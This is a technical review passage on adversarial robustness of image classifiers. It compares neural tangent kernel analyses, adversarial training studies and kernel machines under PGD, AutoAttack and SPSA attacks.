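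A control experiment by Loo and colleagues is also consistent with masking. They took networks after 10 epochs of adversarial training and continued on ordinary images, either with the kernel frozen or with all the parameters free to change as usual. In both cases, they subtracted the original network's output. They measured how far the kernel moved with

$$S(K_1,K_2) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

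where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This distance is zero if one kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

| Second stage | Kernel distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.33% | 48.73% |
| Centred, kernel frozen | 0 | 81.73% | 62.09% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.014 | 82.11% | 44.99% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.01 | 0.029 | 82.21% | 44.39% |
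| Centred, batch normalisation not frozen | 0.0012 | 30.80% | 19.45% |

Loo and colleagues concluded that the kernel must stay frozen to keep its full robustness. A distance of 0.014 means that the two kernel matrices, scaled to the same size, differ by about 17% of that size, so the kernel changed noticeably. But in the last row, accuracy fell much more even though the kernel changed much less. The gain of 13 points over the original network also appeared only in the model with discontinuous features. The difference between two ReLU networks is continuous, so PGD can follow it more easily, though very short, steep ramps could still make the attack fail.

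Their transfer experiment is ambiguous for the same reason. Adversarial examples made for centred classifiers were far less effective against the fully trained network than those made for linearised classifiers. The centred classifiers may rely on different features, as Loo and colleagues suggest, or PGD may have produced weak perturbations for them. Attacking the centred classifiers with images made for ordinary networks, and with a gradient-free method, would help decide between these explanations.

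Loo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only PGD, which they call "unproven against networks under centered or linearized dynamics". Their baseline was also rather weak. With a budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 35.80% robust accuracy, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 43.7% with the same architecture under 20-step PGD. Centred training at this budget gave 49.15% with the adversarially trained kernel and 32.29% with the ordinary one. The pattern therefore holds at both budgets, but it was tested only against PGD.

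Nobody seems to have repeated the centred experiments with stronger attacks in 2025 or 2026. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, from 2025, cites both the study that ran them and the paper by Tsilivis and Kempe. In theoretical work from April 2026, Hou and colleagues still described the robustness of ordinarily trained NTK models as largely unexplored. Until someone repeats the experiments with stronger attacks, the 41% and 76% are best read as upper bounds that could be far too high.

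### Are the early kernels to blame?

Loo and colleagues also froze the kernel at different epochs of ordinary training. Kernels from later epochs gave more robust centred classifiers, until the kernel stopped changing much. The network stayed fragile throughout. They inferred that it is fragile partly because of the kernels active early in training, and that the more robust late kernel contributes too little to compensate.

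The integral formula behind the path kernel shows how this could happen. It weights the tangent kernel at each moment of training by the loss derivative, which shrinks as the network fits its labels. In the linearised runs, the term added in the second stage was largest relative to the existing output when that stage began at around epoch 10 to 15. When the stage began at epoch 30, the term was very small because the network had almost fitted the data, leaving little error for the frozen kernel to correct.

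This creates a difficulty for Domingos's path kernel. Suppose the tangent kernel between a test image and a training image is 1 for the first 10 epochs and 10 for the next 90, while the loss derivative is −0.5 for the first 10 epochs and −0.001 for the next 90.

| | First 10 epochs | Next 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the path kernel | 10 | 900 |
| Contribution to the output | 5 | 0.9 |

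The later epochs supply 99% of the path kernel but only 15% of the output. The path kernel could therefore look like the robust late kernel even though the network's predictions came mostly from the fragile early kernels. The exact path kernel largely avoids this problem because its features include the loss derivative. So explaining fragility with a path kernel requires weighting each part of training by its effect on the output.

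The transfer results give some support to the inference about early kernels. Under ordinary training, adversarial examples made for the network at an earlier epoch were more effective against the final network the later that epoch was, rising sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declining. The final network's weaknesses therefore resembled those of the network at about epoch 15 more than those of its final kernel. Examples made with the untrained kernel did not transfer at all, whereas in the very wide networks of Tsilivis and Kempe, the initial kernel gave effective attacks.

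But centring removes everything the network has computed up to epoch $t$, including its random initial output, so it cannot show which part was fragile. The classifiers built on the untrained kernel had no random initial output and still had a robust accuracy of zero, which suggests that this output is not the only cause. Splitting the input gradient of an ordinary network into contributions from each epoch would test this more directly.

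Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* that early training does not determine whether a network becomes robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for the first 90 to 140 of 200 epochs and on attacked images for the rest. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, these networks were about as robust as networks trained on attacked images throughout. Switching at epoch 140 also cut training time from 18,000 to 8,900 seconds.

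The path-kernel sum retains every early kernel's contribution, so later contributions in these networks must have cancelled any fragility the early ones introduced. They can do so because attacked images still have a high loss after the network has fitted the ordinary ones, which gives the late kernels large weights again. Early kernels alone therefore cannot explain why an ordinary network is fragile. The explanation also requires that ordinary training does not penalize that fragility.

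### Whether robust features come first

In the fixed kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe studied, the most robust features tend to be the ones a wide network learns first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that early training is the source of fragility. Their finding is about the order in which a network fits the directions of a single kernel, while that claim comes from comparing kernels from different epochs, each used for the same 100 epochs of further training. A network could fit the most robust directions of an early kernel first even if that kernel has few robust directions.

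Attacking the centred classifiers at several points in the second stage could help distinguish the two accounts. If fragility comes from weak directions that a classifier fits late, a centred classifier should become less robust as it trains for longer on a frozen kernel. If fragility comes from the kernel itself, stopping earlier should help much less.

Keeping only the untrained kernel's robust features had already failed on MNIST, and even adversarial training could not produce a robust classifier from the untrained ResNet-18 kernel. A fixed kernel may be able to support a robust classifier, but the kernel of an untrained ResNet-18 apparently cannot.

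### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Three studies followed the kernel during adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe used a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD, a budget of 8/255 and a fixed learning rate. In both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then more slowly. Under adversarial training, it rotated further but settled after only a few epochs. Loo and colleagues found that ordinary and adversarial training led to two different kernels, each nearly settled within 30 epochs.

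When training switched from ordinary to attacked images at epoch 50, the network's kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start. The kernel from ordinary training is therefore closer to the adversarially trained one than to the initial one. This fits the result that a network can start training on ordinary images and still become robust.

Li and colleagues disagree with the earlier study about when the kernels separate. In their networks, all the training methods led to nearly the same kernel, which hardly changed between about epoch 10 and epoch 100. The kernels changed sharply, and began to differ between methods, only after the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its previous value. The earlier study covered 100 epochs, so it may have missed a second phase of feature learning, and part of the disagreement could come from different learning rates.

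The kernel's size changed even more than its direction. Its norm grew orders of magnitude larger under ordinary training than under adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust model should be more conservative in rating two images as similar. But size alone cannot make a fully fitted kernel machine fragile, because multiplying the kernel by a constant scales $k(x)$ and $G$ equally and leaves $k(x)^\top G^{-1}y$ unchanged. A larger kernel does speed up training, so the network fits weak directions sooner. The kernel may also have grown just because the weights did, since these networks had no weight decay.

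The studies measured the spectrum in different ways. Tsilivis and Kempe computed the share of the 20 largest eigenvalues in the sum of all squared eigenvalues, and found that it was larger under adversarial training. They took this as a sign that the kernel gives more weight to robust features. Loo and colleagues computed the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

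which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of eigenvalues if all are the same. It was higher under adversarial training, which sounds like the opposite result.

A kernel can have a higher effective rank than another and also have a larger share of its squared eigenvalue total in its 20 largest eigenvalues. Suppose two kernels have 500 eigenvalues each. The first has 40 eigenvalues of 1 and 460 of zero, and the second has 20 of 1 and 480 of 0.05. The second has the higher effective rank, 225 against 40, but its 20 largest eigenvalues also make up more of the squared total, 94% against 50%. Its 480 small eigenvalues greatly increase the effective rank but contribute only 6% of the squared total.

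Effective rank does not reliably distinguish robust networks from non-robust ones. Li and colleagues found that it was higher in robust networks only during the first 100 epochs. After the learning rate fell, networks trained with ten-step PGD had about the same effective rank as ordinary networks. Networks trained with one-step attacks also had about the same effective rank, although they had lost their robustness. Another robust network, trained with a method that avoids overfitting to attacked images, had a lower effective rank than all of these.

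A more promising measure was specialisation. It compares how well the kernel for each class output matches that class's labels with how well the kernels for the other outputs match them. Loo and colleagues found less specialisation under adversarial training, which suggests that the classes share more features. Li and colleagues later found that a specialisation close to 1 was associated with robustness, but only when they computed the kernel on attacked images. An explanation based on this measure would be partly circular, because computing it requires attacking the network first.

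Loo and colleagues also visualised the top four eigenvectors by searching for images whose tangent features pointed in the same direction as each eigenvector. The images looked like noise for the untrained kernel, showed some edges after ordinary training, and resembled recognisable classes after adversarial training. These images are suggestive, but they do not show how much each eigenvector contributes to the network's predictions or to its mistakes under attack.

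### Imposing a spectrum

If the spectrum causes robustness, changing it directly should make a network more robust without adversarial training. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues had tried this two years earlier in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), using an idea from neuroscience. Recordings from about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice had shown that the $n$-th eigenvalue of their covariance matrix was roughly proportional to $1/n$ when the mice saw natural images. A theorem in the recording study shows that the eigenvalues of a smooth representation of $d$-dimensional inputs must fall faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$, which is close to $1/n$ when $d$ is large.

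Nassar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pulled the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$ of a hidden layer towards targets $\gamma_n$ proportional to $1/n$:

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n\ge10}\left[\Big(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)^2+\max\Big(0,\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\Big)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the width of the layer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The second term further penalizes eigenvalues that fall too slowly. For the last hidden layer, the penalty shapes the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights, because the covariance matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix of the layer's outputs, after subtracting their mean and rescaling.

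They trained networks on ordinary MNIST images and attacked them with the one-step method and 40-step PGD. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units, the penalty clearly improved robustness. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising only the last layer had no effect on robustness, but penalising all three helped. In a convolutional network, penalising the last hidden layer worked about as well as penalising every layer.

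Controlling the spectrum of the last hidden layer may not be enough to make a network robust. In another experiment, Nassar and colleagues forced the second hidden layer of the fully connected network to have a flat spectrum, with all eigenvalues equal. The network became more fragile, and giving the last hidden layer a $1/n$ spectrum did not fix this. If an early layer magnifies small changes in the input, the later layers receive changes that are already large.

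The attacks again relied on gradients, so masking could account for some of the improvement. A penalty on the input gradient of the loss made the networks more robust than the spectral penalty did, yet their spectra did not follow $1/n$. A $1/n$ spectrum in the last hidden layer was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The eigenvalues also did not determine robustness in the rounding example from Schmidt and colleagues' model.

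## Whether ordinary kernel machines are as fragile as networks

An ordinary kernel machine uses a kernel chosen in advance, without training a network. If the kernel form itself caused adversarial examples, such machines should be at least as fragile as networks. Experiments since 2013 have given mixed results, which depend a lot on the attack.

### Early attacks on kernel machines

Researchers attacked kernel machines at about the same time as deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that the attacker does not need to know the classifier, because a substitute trained on similar data was enough to evade the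 original reliably.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported a partial exception in 2014. They tested a shallow radial-basis network, which scores each class by how close the input is to a learned centre, much as a Gaussian kernel would. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, the one-step attack caused an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 89.4% for their maxout network. The radial-basis network's average confidence was only 1.2% on the attacked images it got wrong and 60.6% on clean images. It therefore misclassified many attacked images but rarely with high confidence, which is a weaker property than robust accuracy.

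Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found a Gaussian support vector machine that appeared robust, then attacked it successfully. Shortening the kernel's length scale from 3.2 to 1 raised clean accuracy on the ten MNIST digits from 87.2% to 94.8% and cut the success rate of a gradient attack from 91.8% to 24.4%. With a short length scale, kernel values are close to zero in the gaps between training examples. A step that lowers the correct class's score can then also lower a competing class's score, so the ranking of the classes stays the same.

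Han and Rubinstein's new attack followed the gradient of the ratio $f_i/f_j$, where $f_i$ is the score of the current class and $f_j$ that of its nearest rival. For positive scores, this gradient points in the same direction as that of $\ln f_i-\ln f_j$, which stays informative when both scores shrink together. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, at every length scale. The average total change was 17.8, equivalent to turning about 18 pixels from black to white. They set no overall limit on the change to a single pixel in this test, so the result does not imply zero robust accuracy at a small $\ell_\infty$ budget. It does show that the earlier 24.4% was mostly due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

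They also proposed a way to predict an attack's success before running it. They measured the share of support vectors (the training examples with nonzero weights) that had one of the opposite class within a distance set by the kernel's width, or length scale. For attacks meant to turn 3s into 4s, this share fell from 100% to 0.3% as the length scale fell from 7.1 to 2.0, and the success of the gradient attack fell from 100% to 14.8%. A kernel explanation should make this kind of advance prediction. But the ratio attack also succeeded against the ten-digit machines at short length scales, so the measure probably predicts when a gradient attack gets stuck rather than how far away the decision boundary is.

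In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. His theoretical results suggested that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned, and that a robust classifier therefore requires either a well-chosen family of models or training aimed at robustness. According to Yadav and colleagues, he tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels, which left open whether other kernels or training methods would produce more robust classifiers.

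### The 2026 comparison

Yadav and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2026. They trained Gaussian and Laplace kernel machines with the squared loss (ridge regression), the hinge loss (support vector machines) and the logistic loss (kernel logistic regression). They compared these with fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10. They also trained fully connected networks and LeNets on attacked images.

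Most experiments used greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels: clothing from FashionMNIST, cursive Japanese characters from KMNIST, and digits from QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. For each type of model, Yadav and colleagues chose the settings with the highest clean accuracy on validation images. This is fair because it does not select any model for its robustness. They then ran 100 steps of PGD as well as AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

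The table gives accuracy under PGD for models trained only on ordinary images.

| Classifier | Clothing, clean | Clothing, 8/255 | Clothing, 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace ridge regression | 90.26% | 66.33% | 30.35% | 92.62% | 86.67% | 69.53% |
| Laplace logistic regression | 88.18% | 73.03% | 48.19% | 92.26% | 85.08% | 62.61% |
| Laplace support vector machine | 90.01% | 69.11% | 34.76% | 90.54% | 82.89% | 60.43% |
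| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.62% | 50.67% | 8.29% | 93.14% | 82.99% | 49.51% |
| LeNet | 90.54% | 26.88% | 0.18% | 95.49% | 87.34% | 57.57% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.57% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 98.61% | 94.99% | 30.65% |

The kernel machines were far more robust than the networks on clothing images. But on KMNIST, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, both networks did better than every kernel machine in the table, and the WideResNet led by more than eight points. The Laplace machines overtook the networks only at larger budgets. So a claim that kernel machines are more robust needs to specify the budget, even for simple images.

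Gaussian logistic regression gave the most striking result, keeping 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under perturbations of up to 40/255 without training on any attacked images. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. Yadav and colleagues had trained these networks on perturbations of up to 16/255, so the limit in the test was 2.5 times the limit in training.

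Gaussian ridge regression kept only 12.5% in the same test, 61 points less than Gaussian logistic regression. That gap is larger than the one between Gaussian logistic regression and the adversarially trained LeNet. Both Gaussian machines are kernel machines with the same type of kernel, so neither property can explain the gap between them, although their length scales may have differed.

One possible reason is that logistic regression starts out as a vote. If all scores begin at zero, the model gives each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, and one step of gradient descent on the weights' functional form produces

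$$f_c(x) = \eta\Big[\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}K(x,x_i)\;-\;\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^nK(x,x_i)\Big].$$

The second sum is the same for every class, so the machine picks the class whose training examples have the largest total similarity to $x$. This rule is close to the local averaging that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved robust in the limit of unlimited data. Further training moves the weights towards fitting individual labels, whereas ridge regression with a small penalty fits them almost exactly from the start. Attacking the logistic model at several points in training would show whether it is robust because its training stopped while it was still close to the total-similarity rule.

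This robustness came with lower clean accuracy. On clothing, Gaussian logistic regression scored 86.95%, compared with 90.54% for LeNet and 93.57% for the WideResNet. On QMNIST, the figures were 97.47%, 98.91% and 99.46%.

### Distances for individual images

A higher robust accuracy could come from a few very stable images or from a boundary that is farther from most images. To distinguish these cases, Yadav and colleagues computed the ratio between models of the $\ell_\infty$ distances they had found by bisection for each image. They did this for the 388 clothing images and for 423 KMNIST characters and 479 QMNIST digits. All the models classified the clothing images correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy could not affect that comparison.

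For the median image in each of the three sets, fooling Gaussian logistic regression took a larger perturbation than fooling the adversarially trained networks, and on KMNIST it was nearly twice as large. Ridge regression was also harder to attack than an ordinary fully connected network for most images. But each distance is the smallest perturbation the attack found, so the results overestimate the kernel machines' robustness if the attack is less effective against them.

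Yadav and colleagues also found a way to train kernel machines against attacks. To first order, an $\ell_\infty$ attack raises the output by $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, so for two classes they minimised

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(f(x_i)) + \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2.$$

The gradient penalty adds terms with the kernel's derivatives at the training points, so the solution is no longer an ordinary weighted sum of kernel values. A related method for ten classes gave a Gaussian machine with 88.40% clean accuracy on KMNIST and 82.40% at 20/255. Training it took about a day, compared with half a minute for ordinary kernel logistic regression. Penalising the slope directly is more targeted than changing the kernel, and it worked as the first-order formula predicts.

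### Harder images and tables of data

The kernel machines' advantage was much smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes against frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to four points on four of the five pairs. LeNets were about as robust as kernel machines under $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Yadav and colleagues write at one point that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results do not support that for LeNets.

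On SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, Laplace ridge regression was about as robust as a fully connected network. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on simple data sets where kernel machines are competitive. It is therefore still unclear whether kernel machines keep their robustness advantage on data that require a good learned representation.

They also tested the models on three tabular datasets, using an attack designed to keep each altered record plausible. At the largest attack budget, ridge regression kept 85.9% accuracy on the Bank Marketing data, and a fully connected network kept 64.6%. On the Adult data, the network did better, with 60.0% against 40.0% for ridge regression. These accuracies cover only records that still satisfied the constraints after the attack, so the models may not have been tested on the same records.

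### Why learning features lowered robustness

Recursive feature machines add feature learning to a chosen kernel. They replace $K(x,z)$ with

$$K_M(x,z)=K(\sqrt M\,x,\sqrt M\,z), \qquad M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Training begins with $M$ equal to the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary kernel machine. The method fits this machine, computes $M$ from its input gradients, then fits another machine with the updated kernel. Each later round stretches the input space along directions in which the previous machine's output changed quickly, and shrinks it along the others.

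This helped clean accuracy on SVHN but reduced robustness at larger budgets, as Yadav and colleagues found with a Gaussian kernel.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Gaussian kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.56% | 82.46% |
| 2/255 | 53.86% | 56.59% |
| 4/255 | 46.01% | 36.08% |
| 8/255 | 34.44% | 21.29% |

With Laplace kernels, more rounds of feature learning also lowered robust accuracy on the image sets tested. Yadav and colleagues did not establish why, but the formula for $M$ suggests a reason. Suppose all the gradients equal one vector $g$, so that $M=gg^\top$. A perturbation $\delta$ then has length $|g\cdot\delta|$ in the stretched space. If the image has 784 pixels and the entries of $g$ are equal in size, an attack that follows the signs of $g$ and a perturbation with random signs have the same length in the original space, but the attack is 28 times as long in the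 stretched space.

The stretching also moves the classes apart, so it does not always make the machine fragile. It should make the machine more fragile when $g$ points only partly along the visible differences between classes, because the attack is then stretched by the full factor and the distance between the classes by less. In this case, changing the kernel to suit the data improves accuracy but harms robustness. Learning a new kernel is therefore not enough by itself to prevent fragility, even though the kernels that Loo and colleagues froze later in ordinary training appeared more robust.

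### Smoothness and length scale

The Laplace kernel's feature map magnifies very small changes much more than the Gaussian kernel's does, so one might expect Laplace machines to be more fragile. Yadav and colleagues tested this using ridge regression with Matérn kernels, a family with a smoothness parameter $\nu$. This family includes the Laplace kernel at $\nu=1/2$ and approaches the Gaussian kernel as $\nu$ goes to infinity. They varied $\nu$ while keeping the length scale and ridge penalty fixed.

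Robust accuracy fell as the kernel became smoother on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, although the naive prediction is that it would rise. It showed no clear pattern on clothing. These results are consistent with the inequality based on the RKHS norm, which only limits how fragile a machine can be, but they mean that the smoothness of the feature map is a poor way to rank fitted machines by robustness.

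The size of the perturbations may be part of the reason. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 40/255, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 4.4. With a length scale of 2, the feature distances are then 1.35 for the Gaussian kernel and 1.33 for the Laplace kernel. The Laplace kernel's sharp peak, which distinguishes the two kernels at short distances, hardly matters at this range. At 8/255, the feature distances are 0.43 and 0.84, so the peak still matters.

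The training loss also changed the ranking. With the logistic loss, the Gaussian machines were generally more robust than the Laplace ones. On KMNIST at 40/255, the figures were 73.4% and 12.5%, respectively. An explanation based on smoothness would have to account for both orderings.

Shorter length scales generally made Laplace ridge regression more robust but often reduced its clean accuracy. For Gaussian kernels, the effect varied between data sets. The Laplace result is again the opposite of what the feature map would suggest, since a shorter length scale magnifies small input changes more.

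A limiting case shows how a steep kernel can still give a stable classifier. As the length scale goes to zero, the kernel value between any two different images vanishes, the Gram matrix approaches the identity, and the weights approach the labels. The nearest training example then outweighs all the others, so the machine copies its label. If the nearest example is at distance $a$, an example of another class is at distance $b$, and the two are $c$ apart, the attacker must move the image at least

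$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2c}$$

before the second example becomes the nearer one. With distances of 5, 7 and 8, that is 1.5, however short the length scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier is often less accurate on clean images, which fits the trade-off that Yadav and colleagues observed. But this is also the setting in which Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack got stuck, so part of the gain could be an artefact.

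### How far the checks rule out gradient masking

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from changes in the output under random perturbations. If SPSA had fooled a model more often than PGD did, that would have indicated that the model's gradients were misleading. PGD was the stronger attack on the ordinary kernel machines they report.

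SPSA did expose masking in random feature classifiers with a Laplace kernel. These models approximate the kernel with a finite number of random waves to reduce computation. On KMNIST at 8/255, one model kept 84.62% accuracy under PGD but only 30.12% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute the uninformative gradients to the very high-frequency waves that the Laplace kernel requires. Such waves can point PGD in the wrong direction even if they hardly change the overall shape of the function. Gaussian random feature classifiers showed no masking, and their robustness increased with the number of features.

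The SPSA check can detect severe gradient masking but would miss milder forms, because the attack was much weaker than PGD. On KMNIST at 32/255, Laplace ridge regression kept 72.79% accuracy under SPSA and 35.47% under PGD. SPSA used 16 random directions per step for most models and 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, a gradient estimated from 16 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. The published SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover clothing and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where that model had its most impressive score.

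The white-box tests also have a gap, because they use only one of the four attacks in the standard AutoAttack suite, AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, and it may be inefficient against ridge regression. If the targets are 0 and 1, a well-fitted machine scores about 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Cross-entropy turns these scores into probabilities of 23% for the correct class and 8.5% for each of the others, so the attack pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once. If the ten score gradients have equal length and unrelated directions, this is only about 75% as effective as pushing towards one wrong class. Networks usually have more widely spread scores, so the same loss can concentrate on the highest-scoring wrong class.

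Experiments with two classes avoid this problem, and kernel machines still did better than networks on most pairs of greyscale classes when larger perturbations were allowed, so their advantage on those data is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of loss. A ratio attack like Han and Rubinstein's, adapted to an $\ell_\infty$ limit, would be a useful further test because theirs was designed for kernel machines whose class scores shrink together. Some of the numbers also need checking. For the Gaussian support vector machine on KMNIST at 40/255, the paper gives 16.2% in one place and 3.89% in another.

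PGD can be misleading even when the model has no unusual component. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, altered training images by gradient descent so that NTK regression would do well on attacked test images. Networks trained on the altered images also looked robust. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a small convolutional network kept 97.17% accuracy under 40-step PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Its gradients had almost vanished around correctly classified images.

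Tsilivis and colleagues then repeated the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues built training images from an adversarially trained network's features. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small network trained on such images had 52.91% accuracy under PGD and again 0.00% under AutoAttack. Larger architectures reached at most 0.40%. These results remove much of the original experiment's apparent evidence that suitable data alone can make an ordinarily trained network robust. They don't affect the separate finding that small perturbations contain patterns useful for classifying normal images.

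### The same function space, different results

The robustness of Laplace machines seems surprising given the theory. For inputs of length 1, Chen and Xu proved that the Laplace kernel has the same function space as the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network, and *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* shows that the two kernels' eigenvalues decay at the same rate. Yet Tsilivis and colleagues found that NTK regression on MNIST had a robust accuracy of 0.07%, while Laplace machines kept much higher accuracy in Yadav and colleagues' tests.

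The closest available comparison is with Laplace ridge regression on QMNIST, since both data sets contain handwritten digits and both machines use squared loss.

| | NTK regression | Laplace ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST | QMNIST |
| Clean accuracy | 98.46% | 98.23% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.07% at 76.5/255 | 96.52% at 8/255, 61.80% at 32/255, 30.93% at 40/255 |
| Ridge penalty | None | Tuned between 0.0001 and 1 |
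| Length scale | None to tune | Tuned between 0.05 and 6 |

The NTK figure is for a budget of 76.5/255, almost twice the largest in the Laplace row. Accuracy in that row had already halved between 32/255 and 40/255, and Laplace support vector machines were below 1% at 55/255 on clothing and KMNIST. Laplace ridge regression might therefore also be close to zero at 76.5/255, and the digit results would then not conflict. An adversarially trained convolutional network in the same study kept 88.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 76.5/255, so the task is possible at that budget.

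The other evidence for fragile tangent kernels comes from CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tsilivis and Kempe reduced the accuracy of wide networks near the kernel regime to 0% on cars and planes, though this result is for networks rather than the NTK predictor itself. Tsilivis and colleagues did find very low robustness for NTK regression on ten-class CIFAR-10 at the same budget. But Yadav and colleagues found only a small advantage for ordinary kernel machines on CIFAR-10. The apparent contradiction comes largely from comparing tangent kernels on photographs or at a very large budget with Laplace kernels on greyscale images at smaller budgets.

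The theorems do not rule out a real difference between the two kernels' machines. On the sphere, both kernels have the same eigenfunctions $\psi_k$, and a function $f=\sum_k a_k\psi_k$ has the squared norm $\sum_k a_k^2/\mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ are the kernel's eigenvalues. Two such kernels have the same function space if the ratios of their eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. Multiplying the first hundred eigenvalues by 1,000 leaves the space unchanged but can greatly change which function fits the data with the smallest norm. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* cautions that the two kernels' eigenvalues differ and that their machines may behave somewhat differently.

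Chen and Xu's theorem covers the Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-z\|}$ for every $c>0$, so Laplace kernels of all length scales share one function space on the sphere. Yadav and colleagues found that the robustness of Laplace kernel machines depends on the length scale. Their images do not all lie on a sphere, but this result makes it unlikely that the function space alone determines how robust a machine is.

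Regularisation is probably not the main difference. NTK regression had no ridge penalty, but small and moderate penalties had little effect on Laplace ridge regression. Large penalties helped at large budgets on the greyscale images and gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. These results are also mild evidence against weak directions being the cause, because a penalty $\lambda$ replaces division by $\lambda_i$ with division by $\lambda_i+\lambda$, which limits how much those directions are amplified. The evidence is only mild because a Laplace kernel with a short length scale may have few very small eigenvalues.

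Length scale is a better candidate. For nearly identical inputs, the NTK of a ReLU network with $k$ hidden layers gives about the same feature distances as a Laplace kernel whose length scale is $2\pi/k$ times the norm of the input. For two or three hidden layers and MNIST images with a typical norm of 9, this length scale is roughly 20 to 30 on raw pixel values. Yadav and colleagues' main search stopped at 6, and their Laplace machines were generally more robust at shorter length scales. The NTK may therefore behave like a Laplace kernel with an unfavourable length scale that can only be tuned by changing the architecture or the inputs.

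The match holds only at short range, so this remains a hypothesis. One could test it by fitting both kernels to the same images, scaled to length 1, with the same ridge penalty and a Laplace length scale of $2\pi/k$. If the two machines were equally fragile under the full AutoAttack suite, and the Laplace machine became more robust as its length scale shrank, the length scale would explain the difference. If the NTK machine remained more fragile at the matched length scale, the cause would have to be how the kernels compare more distant images.
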